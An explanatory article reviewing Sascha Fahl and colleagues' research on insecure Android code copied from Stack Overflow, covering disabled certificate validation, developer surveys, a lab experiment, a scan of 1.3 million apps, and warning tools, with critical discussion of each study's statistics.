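# Sascha Fahl's Stack Overflow Studies and the Security of AI-Generated Code

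## Insecure Android apps and where developers look for code

Sascha Fahl is a computer scientist who works on usable security, the study of how people's knowledge and habits affect whether security measures work in practice. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, lists him as tenured faculty since 2021, and he is also a professor at Leibniz University Hannover. In the abstract of his talk *A Holistic Approach to Human Factors in Cybersecurity*, Fahl (2023) described his subject as the gap between cryptography that is secure in theory and the breaches that happen anyway, and counted developers among the people research should help.

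Two of Fahl's papers concern the code that developers find online. For *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) surveyed Android developers and ran a laboratory experiment on how the sources people consult affect the security of their code. Yasemin Acar led the study, and Fahl is the third of six authors. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for code from Stack Overflow. Felix Fischer led that study, and Fahl is the last author, a position often given to a senior researcher in computer security. Developers now also take code from AI assistants, tools built on large language models that write code or answer programming questions, and that code raises the same worry about security.

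Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and answers and vote on them. Many answers include a code snippet, a short example that a reader can copy into a program. Answers with many votes tend to appear near the top. People vote for answers they find useful, usually because the code ran and solved their problem. They may never have considered whether the code is safe, so votes are little evidence of its security. Alfusainey Jallow, a CISPA researcher, said in a press release on idw, a German science news service, that earlier studies had found Stack Overflow, not textbooks, to be the most prominent source that developers consult.

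### How an app checks a server, and how a few lines switch the check off

Most apps exchange data with a server, such as one run by a bank, mail provider or shop. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, protects this traffic with TLS, the successor to SSL. Fahl's early papers call both protocols SSL. Even with encryption, an app can have an encrypted connection to the wrong machine. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone who controls a point on the route, such as the owner of a Wi-Fi hotspot, poses as the server. The attacker decrypts what the app sends, reads or changes it, and passes it on to the real server so that nothing seems wrong.

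Certificates exist to prevent this. A certificate authority, an organisation that phone and browser makers trust, signs a statement that ties a domain name to a public key. When an app connects, the server presents this certificate. The app then has to carry out certificate validation, which means checking that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that it has not expired, that the name on it matches the server the app wanted, and that the server holds the private key belonging to the public one. An attacker can copy the bank's certificate, which is public, but does not have the bank's private key. The attacker can also make a certificate with a new key, but no honest authority will sign it in the bank's name.

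Android does all this by default. Trouble starts when a developer connects to a server with a self-signed certificate, one that the server's owner made without going to an authority. Such certificates cost nothing and are common on test servers. Validation fails, Java raises an error, and the app receives no data. One way to get rid of the error is to replace Android's validator with one's own. Java's name for that component is a TrustManager, and nothing stops a developer from leaving it empty:

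```java
TrustManager[] trustAll = new TrustManager[] {
  new X509TrustManager() {
    public void checkClientTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) { }
    public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) { }
    public X509Certificate[] getAcceptedIssuers() {
      return new X509Certificate[0];
    }
  }
};
```

The flaw is in `checkServerTrusted`, which should inspect the certificate and raise an error if something is wrong with it. Here the method is empty, so it never raises an error, and once another line or two has installed this object, the app accepts every certificate, including an attacker's. The developer can't see the fault on screen, because the error message disappears, the data arrives, and the traffic is still encrypted. A related shortcut keeps the signature check but doesn't check that the name on the certificate matches the server's. An attacker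 then needs a valid certificate for some domain, which anyone can get by registering one.

Two encryption mistakes also recur in this literature, hard-coded keys and the use of AES in ECB mode, and Fischer and colleagues classed both as insecure. A hard-coded key is written into the program, so every copy of the app contains it and anyone who takes one copy apart can decrypt all users' data. AES, the standard cipher, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. In ECB mode it encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of data produce identical ciphertext and patterns in the original remain visible.

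### From broken apps to the developers who wrote them

In 2012 Fahl and colleagues analysed 13,500 popular free apps from Google's app store and found that 1,074 of them, or 8%, contained code that accepted either every certificate or every hostname. The figure counts apps that contained dangerous code, though it is often taken as the share of apps open to attack. Jon Oberheide of Duo Security objected at the time, in Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, that such code may never run, for instance because the developer uses it only in a debugging mode. The researchers did confirm the weakness in a smaller set of apps, which alone had between 40 and 185 million users.

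The following year Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, asked how these faults had arisen. They first checked whether Android was the cause. Apple reviews apps before admitting them to its store, so they installed 1,009 popular free apps on an iPhone and mounted man-in-the-middle attacks on the connections. Of the 697 apps that used SSL, 98 (14%) leaked sensitive information, so Apple's stricter store had evidently not prevented the problem. Oberheide's objection doesn't apply to this figure, because the attacks worked on running apps.

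The researchers then searched Stack Overflow for phrases such as "allow all certificates". They found threads where developers wanted to work with self-signed certificates or make an SSL error go away. Most answers explained how to turn validation off without mentioning that this was dangerous. The threads had more than 30,000 views. For comparison, the researchers searched for certificate pinning, which makes an app stricter by limiting it to certificates its developer has named in advance. They found one thread for Android and two for iOS, with fewer than 600 views between them.

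That contrast is better evidence of what developers wanted than of the quality of advice on the site. A search for "allow all certificates" will find posts by people doing that, and the researchers did not estimate what share of all SSL answers was bad. Someone who viewed a post also may not have copied anything from it.

Fahl and colleagues wrote to the 78 developers behind 82 apps that they had found vulnerable. Of the developers, 39 replied and 14 agreed to an interview; many of those who declined cited their legal departments. Five of the 14 had switched validation off because their test servers used self-signed certificates. They had written code that accepted any certificate, or copied it from forums, and forgotten to remove it before release. So the kind of debugging code that Oberheide considered harmless did exist, but some of it was still active in released apps.

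Three of those five saw the danger once the researchers had explained it. One who did not had tested the claim by routing a phone's traffic through a laptop and inspecting it with the analysis program Wireshark. The developer saw that the traffic was properly encrypted and did not understand what the problem was. The test was a competent check for eavesdropping, but it could not detect an impostor at the other end of the encrypted connection.

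Other interviews described code found online. One developer had used a self-signed certificate in the finished app to save money, and recalled that the forum with the snippet "only said that it makes self-signed certificates work". Another, whose firm normally built server software, said of a certificate problem in an early app that they "implemented the first working solution we found on the Internet". Apps also became insecure in other ways. An iOS developer had relied on a popular networking library that had certificate validation off by default, and several developers had disabled validation because customers wanted to use self-signed certificates.

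Many developers did not fix the fault even after being warned about it. When the researchers downloaded the apps again three months after the warnings, they counted 21 of the 78 developers who had fixed the problem and 51 who had not. The other six apps had disappeared from the stores. (Their figure of 73.1% for developers who did not fix it includes those six; without them it is 71%.) Five of the 14 developers they had interviewed still had broken apps. Fahl and colleagues concluded that neither simpler libraries nor education would be enough, and proposed that the operating system do the validation instead of developers' own code. Developers would choose options in a configuration file, and a switch for test servers would affect only the developer's own phone.

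The 2013 interviews are weak evidence that Stack Overflow makes apps insecure. The researchers did not report how many of the 14 developers had copied a snippet, and they had picked all 14 because their apps were already broken, so there was no group of sound apps for comparison. A developer who copied from Stack Overflow might have written something just as bad unaided. Fahl's later collaborators took much the same view. In *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, a magazine version of the 2016 paper, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) mentioned the interviews as the kind of anecdote that had prompted their work, and said they wanted to know whether the anecdotes were true. (They cite the 2012 paper for the interviews, which are in the 2013 one.)

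### The survey of 295 developers

Acar and colleagues first set out to find where developers in general look things up, not just those with broken apps. They drew a random sample of 50,000 Android developers' email addresses from Google Play and invited the developers to an online survey, which 295 people completed between April and October 2015. The questions covered three security-related topics: HTTPS, encryption, and Android permissions, which apps use to request access to things like the camera or the contact list.

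About half of the respondents, 144, said their apps used HTTPS, and 74 had used encryption to store content. The researchers did not ask whether respondents had dealt with permissions, because every Android developer has to. At least three quarters had looked something up on each topic at least once. For HTTPS and encryption, they mostly used search engines and Stack Overflow, as they did for programming problems in general. These two sources overlap, since a search for an error message often leads to a Stack Overflow thread.

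Permissions were the exception:

| Source for questions about permissions | Respondents | Share of those who had looked the topic up |
|---|---|---|
| Official Android documentation | 91 | 41% |
| Search engines | 67 | 30% |
| Stack Overflow | 64 | 29% |

Acar and colleagues suggest that developers think of permissions as part of Android and therefore go to Android's own pages, whereas certificates and encryption are general topics that turn up everywhere. One respondent wrote that they had no need to google and went directly to the official site. This explanation is a plausible guess about motives, and it means Jallow's description of Stack Overflow as the leading source does not hold for every kind of question.

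Most respondents who had looked up certificates or encryption said they solved such problems much as they solved any other programming problem. On this account, a developer who gets a certificate error pastes it into a search box, tries what comes up, and stops when the app works, as the 2013 interviewees had described. Acar and colleagues concluded that a separate question-and-answer site for secure code would probably fail, because developers would have to recognise that they had a security problem before they thought of going there.

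The survey drew 295 answers, a response rate of 0.59%, or about one developer in 170. If the respondents had been a random sample of all Android developers, percentages based on the whole group would be accurate to within about six points either way. They were not a random sample, because the email addresses were chosen at random but the recipients decided whether to answer. Some of the addresses were probably dead or belonged to company mailboxes that nobody read, so the response rate among developers who saw the invitation may have been higher, by an unknown amount.

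It is also unclear in which direction the result is biased. People who volunteer for a university survey may be more conscientious than their colleagues, in which case the real habits are worse. They may also be hobbyists with more free time, in which case professionals' habits may be better, since large firms may have security teams and rules about copying code. The answers are also self-reported, and developers may not remember where a line of code from two years ago came from. Recruitment is such a persistent difficulty in this kind of research that *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022), again with Fahl as last author, compared six samples of software developers.

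The survey is fairly good evidence that many working Android developers turned to Stack Overflow with security questions in 2015, and the 2013 interviews and the view counts on the threads support this. The rankings are less reliable. The 11-point gap between the official documentation and search engines could easily vanish, or double, in a sample that included the people who didn't respond to the email. The respondents also submitted no code, so the survey could not show how a developer's choice of source related to the security of the result. To study that, Acar and colleagues assigned developers a source in the laboratory and inspected the code they wrote.

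## The 2016 experiment comparing Stack Overflow, books and official documentation

Acar and colleagues recruited 54 people around Washington, DC, and in two German university towns. Everyone had taken a course in Android development or had at least a year's experience, and everyone had answered at least three of five basic Android questions correctly. Students made up 89% of the group, and eight participants worked as Android programmers.

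The researchers assigned participants to four groups in rotation. One group could read only the official Android documentation and another only Stack Overflow. The third had two books, *Pro Android 4* and *Android Security Internals*, and the fourth could use any website and the same books. In the survey, developers had chosen their own sources, so a careful developer might both prefer the documentation and write safer code. Assigning participants to groups in rotation largely removes that problem.

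Everyone then worked on the same unfinished app for tracking how much time its user spent at home, at work and elsewhere. They did four tasks in random order, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. Neither the introduction nor the instructions mentioned security, although the tasks about HTTPS and passwords hinted at it. The researchers had checked beforehand that every source contained a secure solution to every task.

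| Task | A secure solution | An insecure solution |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a connection to HTTPS despite a certificate error | Accept only the certificate or name that belongs to this server | Accept any name, or any certificate |
| Make a component available to the same developer's other apps | Require the developer's signature on the other app | Open the component to every app on the phone |
| Store the user's login and password on the phone | Keep them in storage private to the app | Make them readable to other apps, for instance on the memory card |
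| Make a button that phones customer support | Use the dialling function that needs no permission | Use the calling function, which needs an extra permission |

The insecure solutions differ widely in how much harm they can do. An unnecessary permission to make calls is merely untidy, but other apps can read a password stored on the memory card. The overall results count each as one insecure solution.

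### The certificate-error task

The app fetched data over unencrypted HTTP from locationtracker.org, a site the researchers had made for the study. Participants had to change the connection to HTTPS. The server was the right one, but its certificate was for secure.locationtracker.org, so Android found a name mismatch and raised an error.

A participant could deal with this safely by telling the app which name to expect. In Java the two kinds of solution can look like this:

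```java
// Secure here: expect the name that is on this certificate
public boolean verify(String hostname, SSLSession session) {
  return HttpsURLConnection.getDefaultHostnameVerifier()
      .verify("secure.locationtracker.org", session);
}

// Insecure: accept any name
public boolean verify(String hostname, SSLSession session) {
  return true;
}
```

With the first version, Android still checks the authority's signature, so an impostor would need a genuine certificate for secure.locationtracker.org. The researchers also counted it as secure to pin the mismatched certificate or to insist that the app get a correct one. Disabling validation altogether, as the empty TrustManager does, counted as insecure.

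Both versions look the same when the app runs, but the insecure one is shorter and works for any website without changes, so it is convenient to post as an answer.

### Functional solutions and secure solutions

Two researchers independently scored each piece of code. They first checked whether it was functional, meaning that it compiled and did the assigned task. They scored only functional code for security.

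The Stack Overflow group produced functional solutions for 67% of its tasks and the book group for 66%, but the group with the official documentation managed only 40%. The gap between Stack Overflow and the documentation was statistically significant (p = 0.015), which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.5% of the time if the two sources were equally helpful. On security the order was different:

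| Source | Functional solutions | Secure | Insecure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |

Functional solutions were significantly more likely to be secure when participants used the official documentation (p = 0.005) or books (p = 0.01) than when they used Stack Overflow. The statistical model accounted for each participant contributing up to four solutions. The difference between participants who could choose their own resources and those who used Stack Overflow narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07), but with so few participants, this is not evidence that the two groups' solutions were equally secure.

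The group using Stack Overflow and the group using the official documentation each wrote 18 secure functional solutions. The Stack Overflow group also wrote 17 insecure solutions, compared with three from the documentation group, which mostly had unfinished or broken code instead.

The number of tasks each group faced is slightly unclear. The magazine article mentions 14 participants in the Stack Overflow group, which would mean 56 tasks, and 35 out of 56 is 62.5%. But the article reports 67%, which fits 13 participants and 52 tasks. The calculations here assume 13 participants, though either percentage is far above 40%.

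More seriously, the security percentages leave out every task without a functional solution. In the certificate task, 20 participants mentioned security while they worked, and nine of them later gave up because the task was too hard or would take too long for a study. Some of the people most alert to the danger therefore have no security score for that task. The documentation group's 86% depends heavily on the time limit, because the group had no functional solution for 31 of its 52 tasks. If its members had eventually finished all 31 insecurely, their secure share would have been 35%, and if they had finished them all securely, 94%.

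A safer comparison is insecure solutions as a share of all the tasks a group faced, because abandoned tasks stay in the total and selection doesn't affect the result. Within the half hour allowed, Stack Overflow led to insecure functional code in 17 of 52 tasks (33%), compared with 3 of 52 (6%) for the official documentation. The experiment doesn't show what the documentation group would have done at work, where developers with a deadline would have kept going after 30 minutes and many would have opened Stack Overflow.

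Books look best overall, with 27 secure functional solutions in 56 tasks. Participants rated books the hardest source to use, and only six of the 14 in the book group had ever used one while programming. But the researchers chose both books, including one on Android security, and knew that they contained the answers, which a developer buying a book can't be sure of.

Fourteen participants worked, or had recently worked, as programmers. These professionals completed 2.8 of the four tasks on average, against 2.1 for the others, but their functional solutions were only slightly more likely to be secure (69% against 66%). The data don't support attributing the poor results to the students, but they don't rule it out either, since only three professionals were in the Stack Overflow group and two in the documentation group.

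### How insecure snippets got into the code

The free-choice group comes closest to how developers normally work. Its members began every search on Google, which was the browser's homepage. All of them opened the official documentation, and all but one opened Stack Overflow. For nearly everyone, the documentation made up between 50% and 85% of the pages they opened, not counting Google's. Yet their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. Acar and colleagues noticed that these participants read the documentation for a while and then, as time ran out, often took something from Stack Overflow, usually a copied and pasted snippet.

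Developers with an error message could paste it into the search box and usually find a thread about it with code ready to use. One participant was reassured to find that "many people seem to have the same problem". The official documentation and the books explained the ideas, but participants often could not turn them into a program. Several could correctly describe what a secure solution required, and some even outlined it, but they didn't know what code to write or where to put it. Participants restricted to Stack Overflow, by contrast, complained that they found code but no explanation of it.

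Differences in attention to security do not seem to explain the gap between the groups. In 79% of tasks, participants did not mention security while thinking aloud, with no significant difference between groups (p = 0.92). Only four participants used "secure" or "security" in a search. So the Stack Overflow group was probably about as inattentive as the others, but the material it found was worse.

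Some participants saw the problem and used the code anyway. One said "I know this is a very bad idea", and another said "for a real app, you should not do this!" The second remark counts slightly against the experiment, because the participant knew the app was not real and might have been more careful at work. But the developers whom Fahl and colleagues interviewed in 2013 had left similar shortcuts in released apps.

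Acar and colleagues also scanned a random sample of 200,000 Google Play apps to check whether their tasks resembled real programming. According to the abstract of their 2016 paper, 93.6% of the apps used at least one of the Android functions that participants had used. Many of the participants' mistakes also appeared in these apps. Because the scan did not show where developers had got their code, it is stronger evidence that the tasks were realistic than that Stack Overflow was to blame for the mistakes.

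### The audit of 41 threads

The participants had opened 139 Stack Overflow threads, and the researchers closely read the 41 that concerned the assigned tasks. Twenty of these contained code that a reader could copy into an app: ten had only insecure snippets, seven had only secure ones, and three had both. Of the ten threads with only insecure snippets, three discussed the security implications, and the other seven contained no warning that the code was dangerous.

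The abstract of the 2016 paper includes two percentages from this audit that are easy to misread. It gives 25% of the 139 threads as helpful, which matches the 35 useful threads the researchers counted. It also gives 17% as containing secure snippets, but this matches the seven of 41 relevant threads in which every snippet was secure. Ten of the 41, or 24%, had at least one secure snippet.

A 2024 interview study on AI assistants, co-written by Fahl, appears to report the same figure as 17% of Stack Overflow posts. The audit can't support that, because it covered the threads that a few dozen people found while solving four Android problems, not a random sample of the site. The figure also doesn't mean that the other 83% were insecure, since 21 of the 41 threads contained no ready-to-use code.

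The audit gives mixed evidence on whether upvotes indicate secure code. Threads with code had a median of 12 upvotes, compared with 2.5 for threads without. Among threads with code, those with secure snippets had a median of 145 upvotes and those with insecure snippets had 14, but with so few threads the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). A later study by researchers in Texas, Virginia and Munich, reported in Help Net Security's *Popular coding advice doesn't necessarily equal secure coding advice*, concluded that less knowledgeable users could not rely on the community to separate secure answers from insecure ones.

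The audit covers the threads these participants saw, which may also have changed since. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated six older studies with newer data from the site, and four gave significantly different results.

### Password storage, where copying helped

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn studied how students store passwords and found that copying code is not always bad for security. A program should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string computed from the password that is hard to turn back into it. The program should also mix a random value, called a salt, into the computation so that two people with the same password have different hashes.

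Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, asked 20 computer science students to write the registration code for a social network. The students had up to eight hours and could use anything on the internet. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely and told the others that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Seven of the ten students told to store passwords securely at least hashed them, while none of the other ten stored them securely. In interviews afterwards, many of those who had left the passwords unprotected could explain hashing well.

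In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues extended the experiment to 40 students and logged what each one copied and pasted. Seventeen students copied code for password storage, and 12 of them at least hashed the passwords, the study's minimum for a secure solution. None of the other 23 did. Nine of the 12 scored six out of seven points on a stricter scale.

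The main reason is that most of the pages these nine students copied from contained good code. When a page offered both better and worse examples, students took the better one. One student picked bcrypt, a strong password-hashing method, because it had the most votes on Stack Overflow. The three students who found worse pages got worse results. One of them followed a 2013 tutorial that repeated the hashing step 1,000 times, when the current recommendation was 10,000.

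The strong result from comparing students who copied with students who didn't partly reflects the instructions they were given, though. Of the 17 who copied, 14 had been told to make the passwords secure. Sixteen students in the whole study attempted secure storage, and they were probably almost the same students who copied. The study therefore has almost no evidence on how well students would have done if they had tried to write password protection without copying.

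Naiakshina and colleagues did not dispute the findings on Stack Overflow, and the difference between the two tasks explains much of the contrast. A certificate error means a security check is stopping the app from working, so developers who search for a fix find ways to remove the check. Storing a password as plain text works immediately and raises no error, so developers who search for code to hash passwords already want security, and the pages they find are about providing it. Acar and colleagues' participants had not been told to write secure code and were searching for something that worked.

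### Official documentation with code to copy

Acar and colleagues expected developers to keep using whatever solves their problem fastest, and looked for ways to make that safer. They considered asking Stack Overflow to let users rate answers for security and to rank answers by those ratings, but few users have the expertise to judge security, and people would have a motive to game the ratings. They preferred to add secure, working examples to the official documentation for developers to copy and paste. Documentation writers would watch question-and-answer sites to see which problems developers run into, and keep adding examples as new problems appeared.

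The free-choice group's behavior gives some reason to think this would work. Its members visited the official documentation before falling back on Stack Overflow, so they might have found a good snippet in the documentation first. The password studies also support the idea, since students who looked for secure code generally used the best example on the page.

Security examples in documentation help only developers who look for them. A certificate error prompts developers to look, but storing passwords in plain text causes no error that would. In the 2018 study, ten of the students who had no instruction about security used Spring, a framework with a built-in component for hashing passwords, and none of them stored passwords securely.

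Official documentation can also contribute to insecure code. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (2020) found vulnerable certificate validation code in 5,511 of 15,000 apps, or 37%, and attributed this partly to official documentation that did not make the risks clear. By then Android had a configuration file for network security, much like the one Fahl and colleagues had proposed in 2013. In 89% of the apps that used custom settings in this file, those settings were less secure than Android's defaults.

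## The 2017 search for Stack Overflow code in 1.3 million Android apps

In 2017, Fischer and colleagues tried to trace how much of Stack Overflow's code ends up in apps that people use, which the laboratory experiment could not show. They collected security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, classified them as secure or insecure, and searched for them in 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play.

### Collecting and labelling the snippets

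The researchers downloaded Stack Overflow's posts in March 2016 and kept the 818,572 questions and 1,165,350 answers tagged "android". They extracted the code from these posts and kept the snippets that called a security library, such as Java's libraries for encryption and TLS. Posted code often leaves out the line that names the library, so they used a tool called JavaBaker to work out which library each call belonged to. This left 3,834 distinct snippets, 2,474 from questions and 1,360 from answers.

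Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 answer snippets by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They called a snippet insecure only if it was clearly vulnerable, for example if it contained a hard-coded key. They called it secure if its security depended on a value the developer would fill in, and they also counted 342 snippets unrelated to security as secure. By this standard, 420 of the answer snippets were insecure. Every custom TrustManager the reviewers found in the answers was empty, although the legitimate reason to write one is to make the certificate check stricter.

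To classify the snippets posted in questions as secure or insecure, the researchers trained a support vector machine, a program that learns to sort items into two classes from labelled examples. They represented each snippet as a collection of words, with no information about what the code does. A word counted for more if it occurred often in the snippet and for less if it occurred in many other snippets, so a common Java word like `return` had little influence. These weights made each snippet a point in a space with one dimension per word, and the support vector machine looked for the boundary that separated secure from insecure points by the widest margin.

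The researchers tested the classifier in five rounds, each time training it on four fifths of the labelled snippets and trying it on the rest. In the best round, it flagged 72 snippets as insecure and was right about 65, a precision of 0.903. That round contained 84 insecure snippets, so the classifier's recall, the share of insecure snippets it caught, was 65/84, or 0.77. Reporting the best round makes the classifier look better than an average of all five would. *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!* (Fischer, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reported a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.75 for the same classifier.

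The study counted 1,161 of the 3,834 snippets (30%) as insecure. The 420 from answers match the hand count, so the classifier's errors mainly affect the 741 from questions. At a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.75, the classifier misses insecure snippets more often than it wrongly flags secure ones, so a count of 741 would correspond to about 840 insecure snippets. The 30% is therefore probably slightly low, provided the classifier works as well on questions as on the answers it learned from.

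### Matching snippets to compiled apps

Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, without the source code, so the researchers could not search the apps for a snippet's text. Instead, they converted snippets and apps into the same intermediate form. Many snippets are fragments with missing pieces or stray text, and the search left out about a quarter of them because they could not be converted.

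For each method (a named block of code in Java), the researchers then built a program dependency graph. Each point in the graph is an instruction, and arrows run from it to the instructions that use its result. Renaming a variable or swapping two unrelated lines does not change the graph. Comparing millions of graphs directly would take far too long, so they split each graph into its unconnected parts and summarised each part as a list of numbers. For each type of instruction, the list records how often it occurs and the largest number of arrows leaving any one instruction of that type.

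To compare two lists *a* and *b*, each with *n* entries, the researchers took the smaller number at every position and added these up, then divided by the total of the larger numbers:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\min(a_1,b_1)+\dots+\min(a_n,b_n)}{\max(a_1,b_1)+\dots+\max(a_n,b_n)}$$

Identical lists score 1, and Fischer and colleagues required a score of at least 0.91 for a match. Suppose a snippet has the list (4, 2, 1, 3) and some code in an app has (4, 2, 1, 4), though real lists are much longer. The smaller entries at each position add up to 10 and the larger ones to 11, so the score is 10/11, or 0.909, which is just too low. For a snippet twice as long, with (8, 4, 2, 6) against (8, 4, 2, 7), the score is 20/21, or 0.952, which passes. A small edit can therefore hide a short copied snippet but not a longer one. The researchers took the threshold from the 91% average accuracy of the tool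 that reconstructed incomplete snippets, rather than from a test of which value best separates copies from other code.

To count as a match, similar app code also had to contain all the snippet's constants, such as keys and cipher names, in the same method as the names of the security methods the snippet called. The arrangement of methods and classes had to match the snippet's too. These conditions make accidental matches less likely, but they also exclude some real copies. If a developer copies an encryption example and replaces its sample key with another hard-coded key, the app has the same flaw but doesn't match.

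### One snippet behind most of the matches

The search found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. One piece of code, an empty TrustManager that accepts every certificate, accounts for most of this:

| Apps containing | Number | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Any security-related snippet | 200,672 | 15.4% |
| An insecure snippet | 196,403 | 15.0% |
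| The empty TrustManager | 180,388 | 13.8% |
| Any other insecure snippet | 43,941 | 3.4% |

Nearly 28,000 apps are counted in both of the last two rows. Only 16,015 apps, or 1.2% of the total, were in the insecure group solely because of other snippets. Matches for encryption were similarly concentrated, though there were fewer of them. Of the 21,239 apps that matched an insecure snippet for symmetric encryption, 18,000 matched the same one, which uses AES in ECB mode.

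The figures for secure code are harder to use. Fischer and colleagues found insecure TLS snippets in 183,268 apps and secure ones in only 441. The second count misses most apps that handle TLS correctly, because Android validates certificates by default and their developers usually write no validation code that could be matched. Fischer and colleagues also compared the 196,403 apps that had an insecure snippet with 73,839 that had a secure one, but the figure of 73,839 doesn't fit their other totals. They counted 506,922 apps with some snippet labelled secure and 408,011 with the most common of these snippets, which was not security-related, so at least 98,911 apps must have contained a different snippet labelled secure.

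The apps with insecure snippets included 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical ones. The researchers did not attack any of them, and cited the 2012 study as evidence that attackers can exploit an empty TrustManager in practice.

### Whether developers copied the code

The method cannot be used to tell whether an empty TrustManager came from Stack Overflow. An empty method has no instructions, so its graph and its lists of constants and method names are also empty, which leaves nothing to compare. Fischer and colleagues therefore added a special rule that looked for empty methods named `checkClientTrusted`, `checkServerTrusted` and `getAcceptedIssuers`. They wrote that the rule produced no false positives. That may be true of finding empty TrustManagers, but Java requires those three names in any TrustManager of this type, so a developer who left the methods empty without ever visiting Stack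 Overflow would count as having copied.

Most of the matches were also to code in questions. Of the 200,672 apps, 198,347 matched a snippet from a question and 40,786 matched one from an answer. People look for solutions in answers, and the code in a question is often what the asker already had, so it was in circulation before it was posted. Part of the imbalance may come from the matching rules. Every method in a snippet had to match, so a post containing only the empty class would be much easier to match than an answer that included the same class in a longer example.

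The authors concede that they have not proved where the code came from, since developers could have copied it from another site that was also the source for Stack Overflow. They point out that Stack Overflow is the most popular site of its kind, that Acar and colleagues had found developers relying on it for security problems, and that snippets with more views turned up in more apps. The first two points make copying plausible. The third is weaker than it looks, because a common problem brings many readers to a post and also leads many developers to write the same short fix themselves or find it elsewhere.

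Shared libraries are another possible source of matches. If a popular library contained an empty TrustManager, every app that used it would match, even if the app's developer had copied nothing. Fischer and colleagues describe no step that excluded library code. They found one snippet in 408,011 apps, 31% of the total. It is unlikely that so many developers copied the same few lines from one post. A shared library, or code so ordinary that many people write it, is a better explanation.

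In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues took more precautions when they looked for Stack Overflow code on GitHub, a site where programmers publish source code. They ignored snippets shorter than ten lines, because many of these were so trivial that a match meant little. An empty TrustManager would be near or below that limit, depending on its layout. They also checked dates and found that for 17,694 of 102,236 matching passages (17%), the project had contained the code before any matching snippet appeared on Stack Overflow. The 2017 study describes no such check. Jallow and colleagues accept that some code may still have reached both sites from a third source.

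The most convincing matches in the 2017 study are probably those with arbitrary constants. For example, 7,991 apps matched an insecure answer about random numbers, and every answer in that group started the random number generator from a fixed piece of text. Two developers are unlikely to invent the same text independently, although a library could have carried it into many of the apps. The study is good evidence that about one free app in seven contained an empty TrustManager, which is dangerous wherever it came from, but much weaker evidence that the developers of those apps copied it from Stack Overflow.

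### Votes, views and warnings

Fischer and colleagues also asked whether Stack Overflow's scores and view counts could help readers avoid insecure code. Average scores were similar, at 4.8 for secure snippets and 4.4 for insecure ones, and the insecure answers had nearly twice as many views (8,117 against 4,341). In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Grossklags and colleagues (2019) found that posts with insecure snippets had higher average scores than posts with secure ones, so which kind scores higher depends on the sample.

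Among insecure snippets, the popular ones appeared in more apps. The researchers ranked these snippets by the number of apps they matched and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter:

| Insecure snippets | Top quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, questions | 1.87 | 1.27 |
| Average score, answers | 7.21 | 6.37 |
| Average views, questions | 2,792 | 1,373 |
| Average views, answers | 11,915 | 7,805 |

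Snippets that commenters had warned about also appeared in more apps than those without warnings, and the empty TrustManager at the top of the list had warnings too. Popularity can explain this pattern, so it does not show that developers ignore warnings or that warnings do harm. A widely read post has more people who might copy the code and more who might notice the flaw and comment on it. In the study, insecure answers with a warning averaged 16,534 views, compared with 10,001 for those without. Developers might have copied the code even more often without the warnings.

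Some developers will also have copied a snippet before anyone warned about it. Jallow and colleagues were able to date 29 cases in which a GitHub project contained a vulnerable snippet and someone had pointed out the flaw on Stack Overflow. In 17 cases, the code was in the project before the first warning, which came almost three years later on average. In the other 12, the warning came first. The 2017 study has no dates for when the code entered the apps, so it can't distinguish between these situations.

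### Putting the warning next to the code

Fischer and colleagues planned a browser extension that would run their classifier on any snippet a developer was viewing or copying and flag the insecure ones. They chose this over proposing a separate security score for posts, which might make the site harder to use. In the 2019 study, Felix Fischer developed the idea further with a largely new team that did not include Fahl. They replaced the classifier with a neural network that could point to the dangerous line and explain the problem. They also changed Stack Overflow's pages so that insecure snippets carried a warning and links to safer examples, and a reminder appeared when someone copied insecure code.

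The links depend on safer examples being available. By the network's classification, 6,402 of the 6,442 insecure pieces of code (99.4%) had a secure alternative on Stack Overflow that served the same purpose. So a shortage of secure code does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least for encryption and TLS.

The researchers then gave 27 people, most of them students, an hour for five programming tasks with Stack Overflow as their only source. They randomly assigned 16 to the modified site and 11 to the ordinary one. The random assignment makes this a much better test of warnings than the correlation in the 2017 data. On the TrustManager task, 77% of solutions by people using the modified site were secure, compared with 33% by those using the ordinary one. For generating an encryption key, the figures were 85% and 40%. Both groups did about equally well at getting their code to work.

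These differences are less certain than the reported p-values (below 0.001) suggest. Given the group sizes, the percentages for the key task correspond to roughly 11 of 13 solutions against 4 of 10, and an ordinary chi-square test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.03. The modified site made no clear difference on the other three tasks.

Warnings alone did not stop people from copying insecure code to the clipboard, since the ratio of insecure to secure copying was the same in both groups. The group with the modified site discarded the insecure code more often afterwards, which the researchers credit to the reminder. That is a reasonable guess, but they could not test each measure separately because they switched them all on together. The links to safer examples received only 22 clicks in the whole experiment.

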